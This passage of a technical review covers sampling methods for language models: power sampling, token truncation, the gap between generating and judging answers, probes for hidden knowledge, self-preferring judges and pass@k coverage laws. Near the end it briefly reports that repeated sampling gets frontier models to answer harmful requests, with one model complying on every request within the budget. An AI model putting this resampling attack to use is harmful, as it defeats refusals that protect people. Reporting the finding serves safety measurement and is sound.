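The same exponent α can also barely change the distribution for one question and put almost all the probability on a single output for another. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that, for α just above 1, the new distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the outputs' log-probabilities, which differs between questions.

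### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their method with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own outputs, scored by an automatic check. They chose RLVR because several studies had suggested that it mainly sharpens the base model's distribution. The RLVR models were trained on the MATH problem set with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one final output per question.

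| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
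| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

With the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of RL on mathematics and did better on code, but the RL training used only mathematics problems, so the code results measure how well that training transfers. The Phi comparison is even weaker evidence, because RL made that model worse at code. These results show that small base models can do much better than ordinary sampling suggests, but not that sampling can replace the far more extensive RL used to train frontier models.

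In eight of the nine rows, lowering the temperature alone achieved between about 60% and 80% of power sampling's improvement, without extra computation. Majority voting was also highly competitive. Ji and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 answers scored 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above the RL-trained model.

Three faster versions appeared in 2026. In one, Ji and colleagues estimate the second factor in their formula by generating trial continuations for each of several candidates and checking how probable they are. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes and scored 75.8%. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 74.8%, while low temperature alone reached 68.2%. It added only one point for a model already trained with RL, as expected if RL had already sharpened that model's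 distribution.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the revision method but skipped blocks in which the model was nearly certain of every token, and concentrated revisions around uncertain tokens. This made the method up to 12.6 times faster than their own implementation of Karan and Du's version. Their version scored 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although this was the best result from four settings of the uncertainty threshold. Power-SMC, which develops many partial outputs in parallel and repeatedly replaces low-weight ones with copies of high-weight ones, scored 74.2% on the same test.

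### Why sharpening helps when probability is a weak guide

Sharpening raised accuracy on MATH500 by more than 20 points for both Qwen models. These gains suggest that correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt differed in probability, because the covariance identity implies that sharpening should achieve little when their probabilities are similar.

Part of the explanation is probably that the two findings concern different sets of outputs. Zenn and Geiping looked for correlations among answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25, while the gains from sharpening are relative to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 1, a model sometimes draws an improbable token that ruins a solution. Such slips lower both the output's probability and its chance of being correct, so the covariance is positive. At 0.25, most of these slips are gone, and the model gives high probability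 to the errors that remain. This would explain why low temperature alone achieves most of the gain. It also fits Karan and Du's finding that accuracy changed little once α was above 2.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues support this explanation. The researchers drew eight answers per problem at a temperature of 1 and weighted each answer's vote by the cube of its probability, which corresponds to α = 4. Log-probabilities usually differ so much that the most probable answer dominates the vote. The weighted vote beat a single ordinary sample in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, so probability carried some information about whether these unsharpened answers were correct.

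But the weighted vote also did worse than equal voting in seven of the nine combinations. The largest loss was for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad-style mathematics, where weighting votes by probability did worse than taking a single sample. The model scored 21.5% with a single sample, 34.1% with equal votes and 15.7% with weighted votes.

Yang and colleagues explain how sharpening can make a single output more likely to be correct while making a vote across outputs less reliable. Several moderately probable solutions may lead to the correct answer, while one very probable solution leads to a wrong one. Sharpening favours the very probable solution over the others. In a representative case, it raised the typical probability of a correct output from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading its strongest wrong competitor by 13.2 percentage points to trailing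 it by 7.2.

The choice of benchmark matters too. MATH500, the source of many of the best-known results, is the only one of Zenn and Geiping's six benchmarks where the average correlation among answers to one prompt was positive. On harder problems the benefit can disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests Karan and Du's method with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition:

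| AIME problems | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |

Power sampling was no better than greedy decoding on the older problems, and its lead on the newer ones is far too small to mean much with only 30 problems. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. These results fit Zenn and Geiping's observation that probability is less informative where a model is less accurate.

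The practical methods may work partly because they do not sample from the true power distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran Power-SMC with 64 partial outputs. Within 64 tokens, the weight was so concentrated on a few of them that the group was equivalent to only about eight independent samples. All the final outputs grew from six distinct beginnings. Talwar and colleagues concluded that the method mostly selects probable text and is fairly insensitive to α.

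To test this, they tried simpler methods based on best-of-N. One generates 16 outputs in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and replaces the rest with copies of those four. On MATH500 with the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% |
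| Best-of-N by average log-probability per token | 67.2% |
| Best-of-N with selection every 64 tokens | 70.0% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% |

Choosing the output with the highest total probability, the method closest to looking for the mode, did no better than sampling at low temperature. Regular selection did nearly as well as Power-SMC. A likely reason is that it mostly compares partial outputs of the same length, so short answers gain no advantage from having fewer tokens. On GPQA, however, regular selection scored 29.7%, compared with 31.4% for low temperature.

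Talwar and colleagues also trained models to imitate the power distribution directly, which approximated it more closely than the samplers do. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were much too short, much like the empty translations found by exact search. The instruction-tuned version did better than with any other method they tried, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below its 46.6% with Power-SMC. Closer approximation therefore doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and the samplers can avoid bad modes because they fail to converge.

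### No cut-off separates valid tokens from invalid ones

Truncation depends on a similar premise, that good tokens rank above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in open-ended writing as part of *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a study of 14 language models. They call a token valid if the text so far plus that token can still be completed into an acceptable text. To estimate validity, they added each candidate token to the text, completed it with greedy decoding and had another language model judge the completed text.

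Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the probability ranking. In a story-writing task with Qwen3.5-35B, as the cut-off moved from the first token down to rank 80,000, the proportion of valid tokens among those kept fell sharply near the top of the list, but valid continuations kept appearing even at very low ranks. A cut-off therefore either loses many good continuations or admits many bad ones. Choosing the best cut-off separately at each step did not remove this problem, and larger models did only slightly better.

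If a cut-off keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the valid texts remain reachable, because the losses multiply. Raising the temperature does not solve this, since much of the probability it takes from the most probable tokens goes to invalid ones.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues then removed the tokens they had labelled invalid, only at the first two steps. This produced more varied texts than any ordinary cut-off, with an average diversity score of 0.40 against 0.33 for top-*k*, although scores varied widely between prompts. The model could already produce these other valid texts, but its probabilities were not enough to identify them.

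Ranking tokens by probability was reliable in one much simpler task, naming a random US state. A cut-off given only the number of valid tokens at each step kept every valid token and no invalid ones. Standard methods did worse because they had to estimate that number from the probabilities.

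## When a model ranks an answer highly but rarely produces it

To test how a language model judges an answer, researchers can show it the question and the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and measure the probability it gives to "Yes". This probability often differs from the probability that the model would produce the answer itself. Researchers call this difference the generator-validator gap. It sometimes occurs because the model has knowledge that its outputs don't show, and sometimes because the model judges answers poorly.

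*The Future of Facts* (2026) illustrates both kinds of failure with the capital of France. A model fails as a generator if it answers "London" when asked for the capital, and as a judge if it rejects the statement that Paris is the capital or accepts the statement that London is.

### From yes-or-no consistency to a comparison of scores

An early way to measure the gap was to check whether a model judges its own answers to be correct. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so they added randomness. In some tasks they asked for both a correct and an incorrect answer and checked whether the model's verdicts matched. In others they showed the model its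 answer next to an alternative, in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and the open model Alpaca-30B 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A model that answers "16" and then approves "16" is consistent, even if 16 is wrong. This kind of test also covers only answers that the model gives, so it can't reveal a correct answer that the model would approve but almost never produces.

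Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compared the two scores over many candidate answers, including unlikely ones. They express both scores as log-odds, which are zero when the two possibilities are equally likely:

$$\ell_G = \log\frac{p(a)}{1-p(a)}, \qquad \ell_V = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}.$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of the answer's first token after the question. The other two terms are the total probabilities of the various spellings of "yes" and "no" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The table applies the formulas to the prompt "A poodle is a kind of", using invented probabilities.

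| Answer | Probability as next token | Generator log-odds | "Yes" and "No" when asked | Validator log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 60% | 0.4 | 95%, 3% | 3.5 |
| cat | 0.5% | −5.3 | 3%, 95% | −3.5 |
| mammal | 0.2% | −6.2 | 90%, 6% | 2.7 |

This model ranks "cat" above "mammal" when generating an answer, but "mammal" far above "cat" when judging answers. Rodriguez and colleagues measure the gap by how weakly the two columns of log-odds correlate over a whole set of questions and answers. A model can also favor an answer when generating that it rejects when judging. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, "fruit" was the most probable continuation of a sentence about what olives are, but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

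On questions about categories like these, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B was 0.76, partly because both scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The correlation was 0.55 among correct answers alone and 0.45 among incorrect ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model's judgments to follow the ranking given by its generation probabilities. The correlation on the category questions rose to 0.94. On a task about synonyms, the training made the model much worse at generating, even though it raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.77. The model's mean reciprocal rank, which measures how close the correct words are to the top of its ranking, fell from 17.9 to 0.02 out of 100.

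### Correct answers that people seldom give

A model can judge an answer to be good and still give it a low probability, because probability also depends on how common the wording is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but "heart attack" is much more common. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for how common each answer is before comparing the generator's scores with the judge's, and trains the generator to follow the judge instead of the reverse.

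The correction comes from an idealised model. Asked for a correct answer, it gives only answers it takes to be correct, and asked for an incorrect one, it gives only answers it takes to be incorrect. Let *v* be its probability that an answer is correct, and *f* be how often it chooses that wording when the answer is allowed. The probability of the answer is then *vf* for the first request and (1 − *v*)*f* for the second. Dividing one by the other removes *f*:

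$$\frac{p(a \mid \text{asked for a correct answer})}{p(a \mid \text{asked for an incorrect answer})} = \frac{v f}{(1-v) f} = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

Suppose *v* is 0.95 for both names, while *f* is 0.8 for "heart attack" and 0.05 for "myocardial infarction". The model gives the first name 76% of the time and the second 4.75% of the time. When asked for a wrong answer, it gives them 4% and 0.25% of the time. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 19 for each name, so the corrected scores agree with the judgment. However, *f* may differ between the two requests. The paper assumes the difference is small, and acknowledges that this is hard to check.

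On IFEval, the benchmark of explicit instructions, Gemma-2-9B's raw probabilities ranked a correct response above an incorrect one for the same prompt only 57.5% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Subtracting each response's log-probability without any prompt, a version of the correction that takes less compute, raised this to 81.0% without training. A large part of the apparent disagreement between probability and correctness therefore came from some responses being more probable whatever the prompt.

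Training improved the rankings further. On Python programs from HumanEval, the corrected scores of Gemma-4-31B ranked correct programs above incorrect ones 72.9% of the time before training and 94.2% afterwards, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these tests used fixed sets of responses, and a model can get better at ranking programs while still writing the same program as before. The paper does not show that the model's greedy outputs improved.

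### Answers missing from a thousand samples

The most detailed evidence that models can rank correct answers highly but rarely produce them comes from questions about simple facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. They used about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. Another language model compared every answer with the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it to the candidates.

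They score possible answers to a question and compare each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, under that scoring method, is the proportion of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is perfect if this happens in every pair. Three of the scoring methods use the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked.

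The fourth score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. The probe takes the hidden state for a question and answer, forms a weighted sum of its numbers, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than all the output scores do.

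One of their questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were as follows:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
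| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

"Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The probe ranked it first but gave it less than a 50% chance of being correct. A system that accepted only answers above 50% would therefore have rejected all six, despite the perfect ranking.

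Across the three models, the probe's knowledge score averaged 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than using the probability of generating it.

All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% if the reference answer must also have a probability below 1%.

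Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose a final answer. These are the averages for the three models:

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable candidate | 22.3% |
| Candidate ranked highest by the probe | 23.7% |
| Same, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

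Choosing with the probe gave a 12% relative improvement over greedy decoding. Adding the correct answers missing from the samples would have brought a further gain of about 40% of the greedy accuracy, which is impossible to achieve by choosing among the samples alone. A larger loss, shown in the last row, came from the roughly 20% of questions for which the probe chose a wrong answer even though the samples contained a correct one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses rather than knowledge.

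### Whether the probe finds knowledge or adds it

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, so part of its success could come from that training rather than from the model's own knowledge. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the training and test questions separate and used a linear probe, which can only weigh information already present in the hidden state. They also trained it mostly on questions whose answers the model seemed to have learned, so that the probe would learn to tell answers apart rather than to spot easy questions.

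*Masked by Consensus* (2026) raises a related concern that a probe may rely on features of the question that any model could detect, such as its topic. This concern matters less here because the probe has to rank answers to the same question, which all share the same topic.

Features of the answers are harder to rule out as an explanation. The correct answers in the training set were greedy outputs that matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2. The probe may have partly learned to favour answers written in the style of the reference database. The reference answer that the researchers then added by hand had that style, and some of the model's own wrong answers may not have. Adding wrong answers in the same style would test this.

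*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual questions, but failed on very different tasks. A probe's success on facts about spouses and record labels therefore gives little reason to expect hidden knowledge in mathematics or programming.

Supplying the answer by hand creates a separate problem because it gives the model information. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a smaller hint. They gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on answers longer than one token. But the first token may also help a model guess, just as someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it.

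To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers selected questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely first tokens. They compared it with an incorrect start that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability. If the correct start merely helped the model guess, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. Four models were more confident after the correct start in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of recognition without a trained probe, although the recognition is far from perfect. When the researchers tried 36 possible first characters with one model and used its confidence to choose among them, accuracy improved no more than it did with beam search. The model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

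### The same gap in larger models

*Inside-Out* tested small models from 2024, but in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in frontier models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing name or date. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed question might ask which band played its first gig at that club.

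GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without written reasoning. With reasoning, they failed on 11% to 12%. The models that reason by default recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The definitions produce part of this difference. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. Recall also fails more often for facts from less-visited Wikipedia pages, which chance does not explain. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could directly recall only 63% of the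 encoded facts in the first group, compared with 85% in the second.

Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, but not in multiple-choice format. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the answer but fail to recall it. However, multiple choice is a lenient test of recognition. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), picking the right option was much easier for models than judging each answer separately, which was almost as hard as generating an answer.

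### When the judge is the weaker half

A model may also produce the right answer and then fail to recognise it. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) documents several cases with Japanese riddles in which a model wrote down the correct answer while reasoning, kept searching, and then gave a wrong final answer. We can't infer anything about hidden ability from the model's low rating of the correct answer, because its output had already shown the ability.

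*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares small models trained only to solve problems with ones trained only to judge their own solutions. The models trained to judge also got better at solving, but those trained to solve did not improve correspondingly at judging, even on the same task.

On hard questions, models appear at first to be better at judging answers than at producing them. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. They found that judging improved faster than answering as models became more capable.

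The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a judge can score well by rejecting nearly everything when most answers are wrong. In the main comparison of judging methods, the published figures imply that only 65 of 500 answers were correct. Rejecting all 500 would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any method listed. The most precise method, which required two models to agree after several rounds of checks, accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. People also reviewed answers that had passed a similar set of checks for 91 questions nobody had yet solved, and confirmed answers to 10 of those questions.

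These models are from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, but the base-rate problem applies to any judge. A judge's accuracy should therefore always be compared with the score from giving every answer the same verdict. With a simple prompt, o3 judged answers more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini answered more of the questions correctly.

### Judges that favour their own text

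A model that judges its own output may approve it for the same reasons that made it probable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each of the eight model judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Nie and colleagues found that simple judges overrated their own answers and those of models from the same company, though repeated checks with o3 largely removed the bias.

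*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers highly because they are better, not because it favors them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that judges are less reliable on questions that are hard for them, which are also the questions they tend to get wrong. It therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers one from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

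One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges favor familiar text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability. The evidence suggests that this is only part of the cause. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, a judge's preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with differences in perplexity, a measure that is lower for more probable text. When *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the outputs that each judge found most probable, self-preference remained clear for code but was very slight for health questions.

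A judge's score also depends on which model is labelled as the text's author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score sets of story requirements, which carry no writing style. The judges' preference for their own sets disappeared when the source was hidden. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

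### Telling hidden ability from a bad judge

When a model's outputs and judgments disagree, telling which is right requires questions with known answers. A highly ranked but rarely produced answer is a sign of hidden knowledge if the model's judgments identify correct answers more reliably than its generation probabilities do, even when the wrong answers are plausible and match the correct ones in type and style. If the judgments fail this test, or mainly favour familiar text, the disagreement suggests that the judgments are poor.

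A model may be able to recognise correct answers that it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training, a model with 1 billion parameters could accurately tell valid routes from invalid ones, yet it generated no valid routes. The score depended on how much training had raised a route's probability, so a valid route could score well and still be far too improbable to appear. When a problem requires search, a model's ability to recognise a solution is therefore weak evidence that it could find one.

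The strongest evidence of hidden ability is a model producing the answer without being given any part of it. Sok and colleagues tested for this by drawing 16 samples with written reasoning and without the hint. At least one sample was correct for 77% of the errors that the first-token hint had fixed in Llama-3.1 8B, and for 62% in the 70B version.

Training on other facts can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions, removing any overlap between the training and test facts. After training, the models used greedy decoding to correctly answer 6% to 13% of the test questions that the original models had failed to answer in 128 samples. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Others would probably have appeared with more sampling of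 the original model, since an answer with a 0.2% chance per sample has a 77% chance of being absent from 128 samples.

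## Counting rare successes with pass@k

A rare answer may be missing from 128 samples but appear in 10,000, so any count of rare successes has to state how many attempts the model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled outputs is correct, averaged over tasks. It goes back to a 2019 paper by Sumith Kulal and colleagues on turning pseudocode into programs. OpenAI researchers adopted it in 2021 to test Codex, an early code-writing model.

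*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, counting a problem as solved if at least one sample passed its tests.

As with effective support, if each sample for a task is independently correct with probability *p*, then

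$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The table applies this to three HumanEval problems for which Chen and colleagues report Codex's success rate, and to the earlier invented question, where a correct answer has a 15% probability.

| Task | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy HumanEval problem | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium HumanEval problem | 17% | 84% | 99.6% | 100% |
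| Invented question | 15% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| Hard HumanEval problem | 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

On the invented question, greedy decoding fails every time, but ten samples have an 80% chance of including the correct answer. Pass@k measures only whether a correct output appears, and choosing it from the others is a separate problem.

### Estimating pass@k from a fixed set of samples

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so testers draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the number *c* that are correct. They then calculate how often a random choice of *k* from these *n* samples would include a correct one. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* samples, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only wrong ones. The estimate for one task is therefore

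$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Suppose 3 of 20 samples are correct and *k* is 5. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five samples, 6,188 include no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 6,188/15,504 = 0.60. Putting the raw success rate of 15% into the earlier formula gives a lower estimate, 1 − 0.85⁵ = 0.56.

The first estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any *k* of the *n* samples are *k* independent samples, so each choice has the true chance of including a success, and averaging over all choices doesn't change the expected value. The raw-rate method is biased, as Chen and colleagues point out. Its estimates are too low on average because the pass@k curve flattens as *p* rises, so underestimating *p* lowers the result more than overestimating it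 by the same amount raises it. If the true rate is 1% and both *n* and *k* are 100, the true pass@100 is 63%, but the raw-rate method averages only 47%.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. When *n*, the number of samples per task, equals *k*, each task scores either 0 or 1, so Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100. Noise is worst with only one task. Naskręcki's FrontierMath problem was solved in one of eleven runs, which gives an estimated pass@11 of 100%. If the true success rate per run were one in eleven, pass@11 would be 65%.

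If no sample succeeds, the pass@*k* estimate is zero for every *k*, although the true success rate may be higher. After 200 failures in 200 samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still about 1.5%. A model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 samples.

### Why average accuracy does not determine coverage

Pass@k estimates coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of k samples is correct. Coverage can't be calculated from a benchmark's average accuracy alone. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is 10%, and with 20 samples per task its expected coverage is half of 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 49%. A model that solved every task 10% of the time would have the same average accuracy but an expected coverage of 88%.

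For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty between tasks always lower pass@k when *k* is above 1. Once an easy task has been solved, further samples on it don't raise the score, while hard tasks may need many more. Codex solved HumanEval problems with an average of 28.8% of its samples. If that rate had been the same for every problem, ten samples per problem would have solved 97% of them, but even 100 samples solved only 70.2%.

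Which of two models scores higher can also depend on *k*. With one sample per task, a model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest beats a model that solves every task 10% of the time. With ten samples, the first still solves 30% of the tasks, while the second solves on average about 65%. The pass@k curves of base models and their RL-trained versions can cross in a similar way.

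### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, using up to 10,000 independent samples per problem. In one benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the model has to fix reported faults in real software. Each sample was a complete run in which the model searched and edited the code with tools, so they limited the number of samples to 250 per problem.

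The last column of the table shows what coverage would have been if every problem had had the average success rate.

| Model and benchmark | One sample | Many samples | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) | 100% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) | 86% |

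The SWE-bench Lite result was above the 43% that the best system of the time achieved with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. These models are now old, and current ones solve far more on the first attempt, but the results still show that a model can be capable of much more than a single sample shows.

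More samples did not always help. Eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

### Where the power law comes from

For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could describe the growth of coverage with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

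When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in *k* divides that share by the same factor. This is surprising, because the chance of failing a given problem on all *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. In a simple case, the success rates of different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all *k* attempts is then

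$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Nine samples per problem leave a tenth of the problems unsolved, and 99 leave a hundredth. Each problem's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of samples *k*, but the average across problems falls only roughly in proportion to 1/*k*.

The problems left unsolved after *k* attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/*k*, so average pass@k depends on how many problems have success rates very close to zero. If the share of problems with a success rate below a small threshold *t* is proportional to *t*ᵇ, the unsolved share follows a power law, falling in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ. With *b* = 0.3, taking ten times as many samples only halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the distribution of success rates has this kind of tail near zero.

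Their data fit the explanation. On 128 MATH problems, each problem's curve was exponential while the average followed a power law. The same was true of repeated attempts to get several frontier models to answer harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its average rose faster than any power law because every harmful request succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of very hard cases.

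The power law can't hold forever on a benchmark with a finite number of problems, because eventually only the hardest few remain unsolved. The average failure rate then falls exponentially, as it does for a single problem, unless the model has no meaningful chance of solving those that remain, in which case coverage stops rising. A good fit up to 10,000 samples is therefore weak evidence that coverage would reach 100%.

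### Sampling until the model succeeds

With a fixed number of samples, a success rate of one in 100,000 usually looks the same as zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. It keeps sampling until the model has succeeded *r* times, so it uses more samples on harder tasks. If this takes *K* samples, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and usually capped sampling at 100,000.

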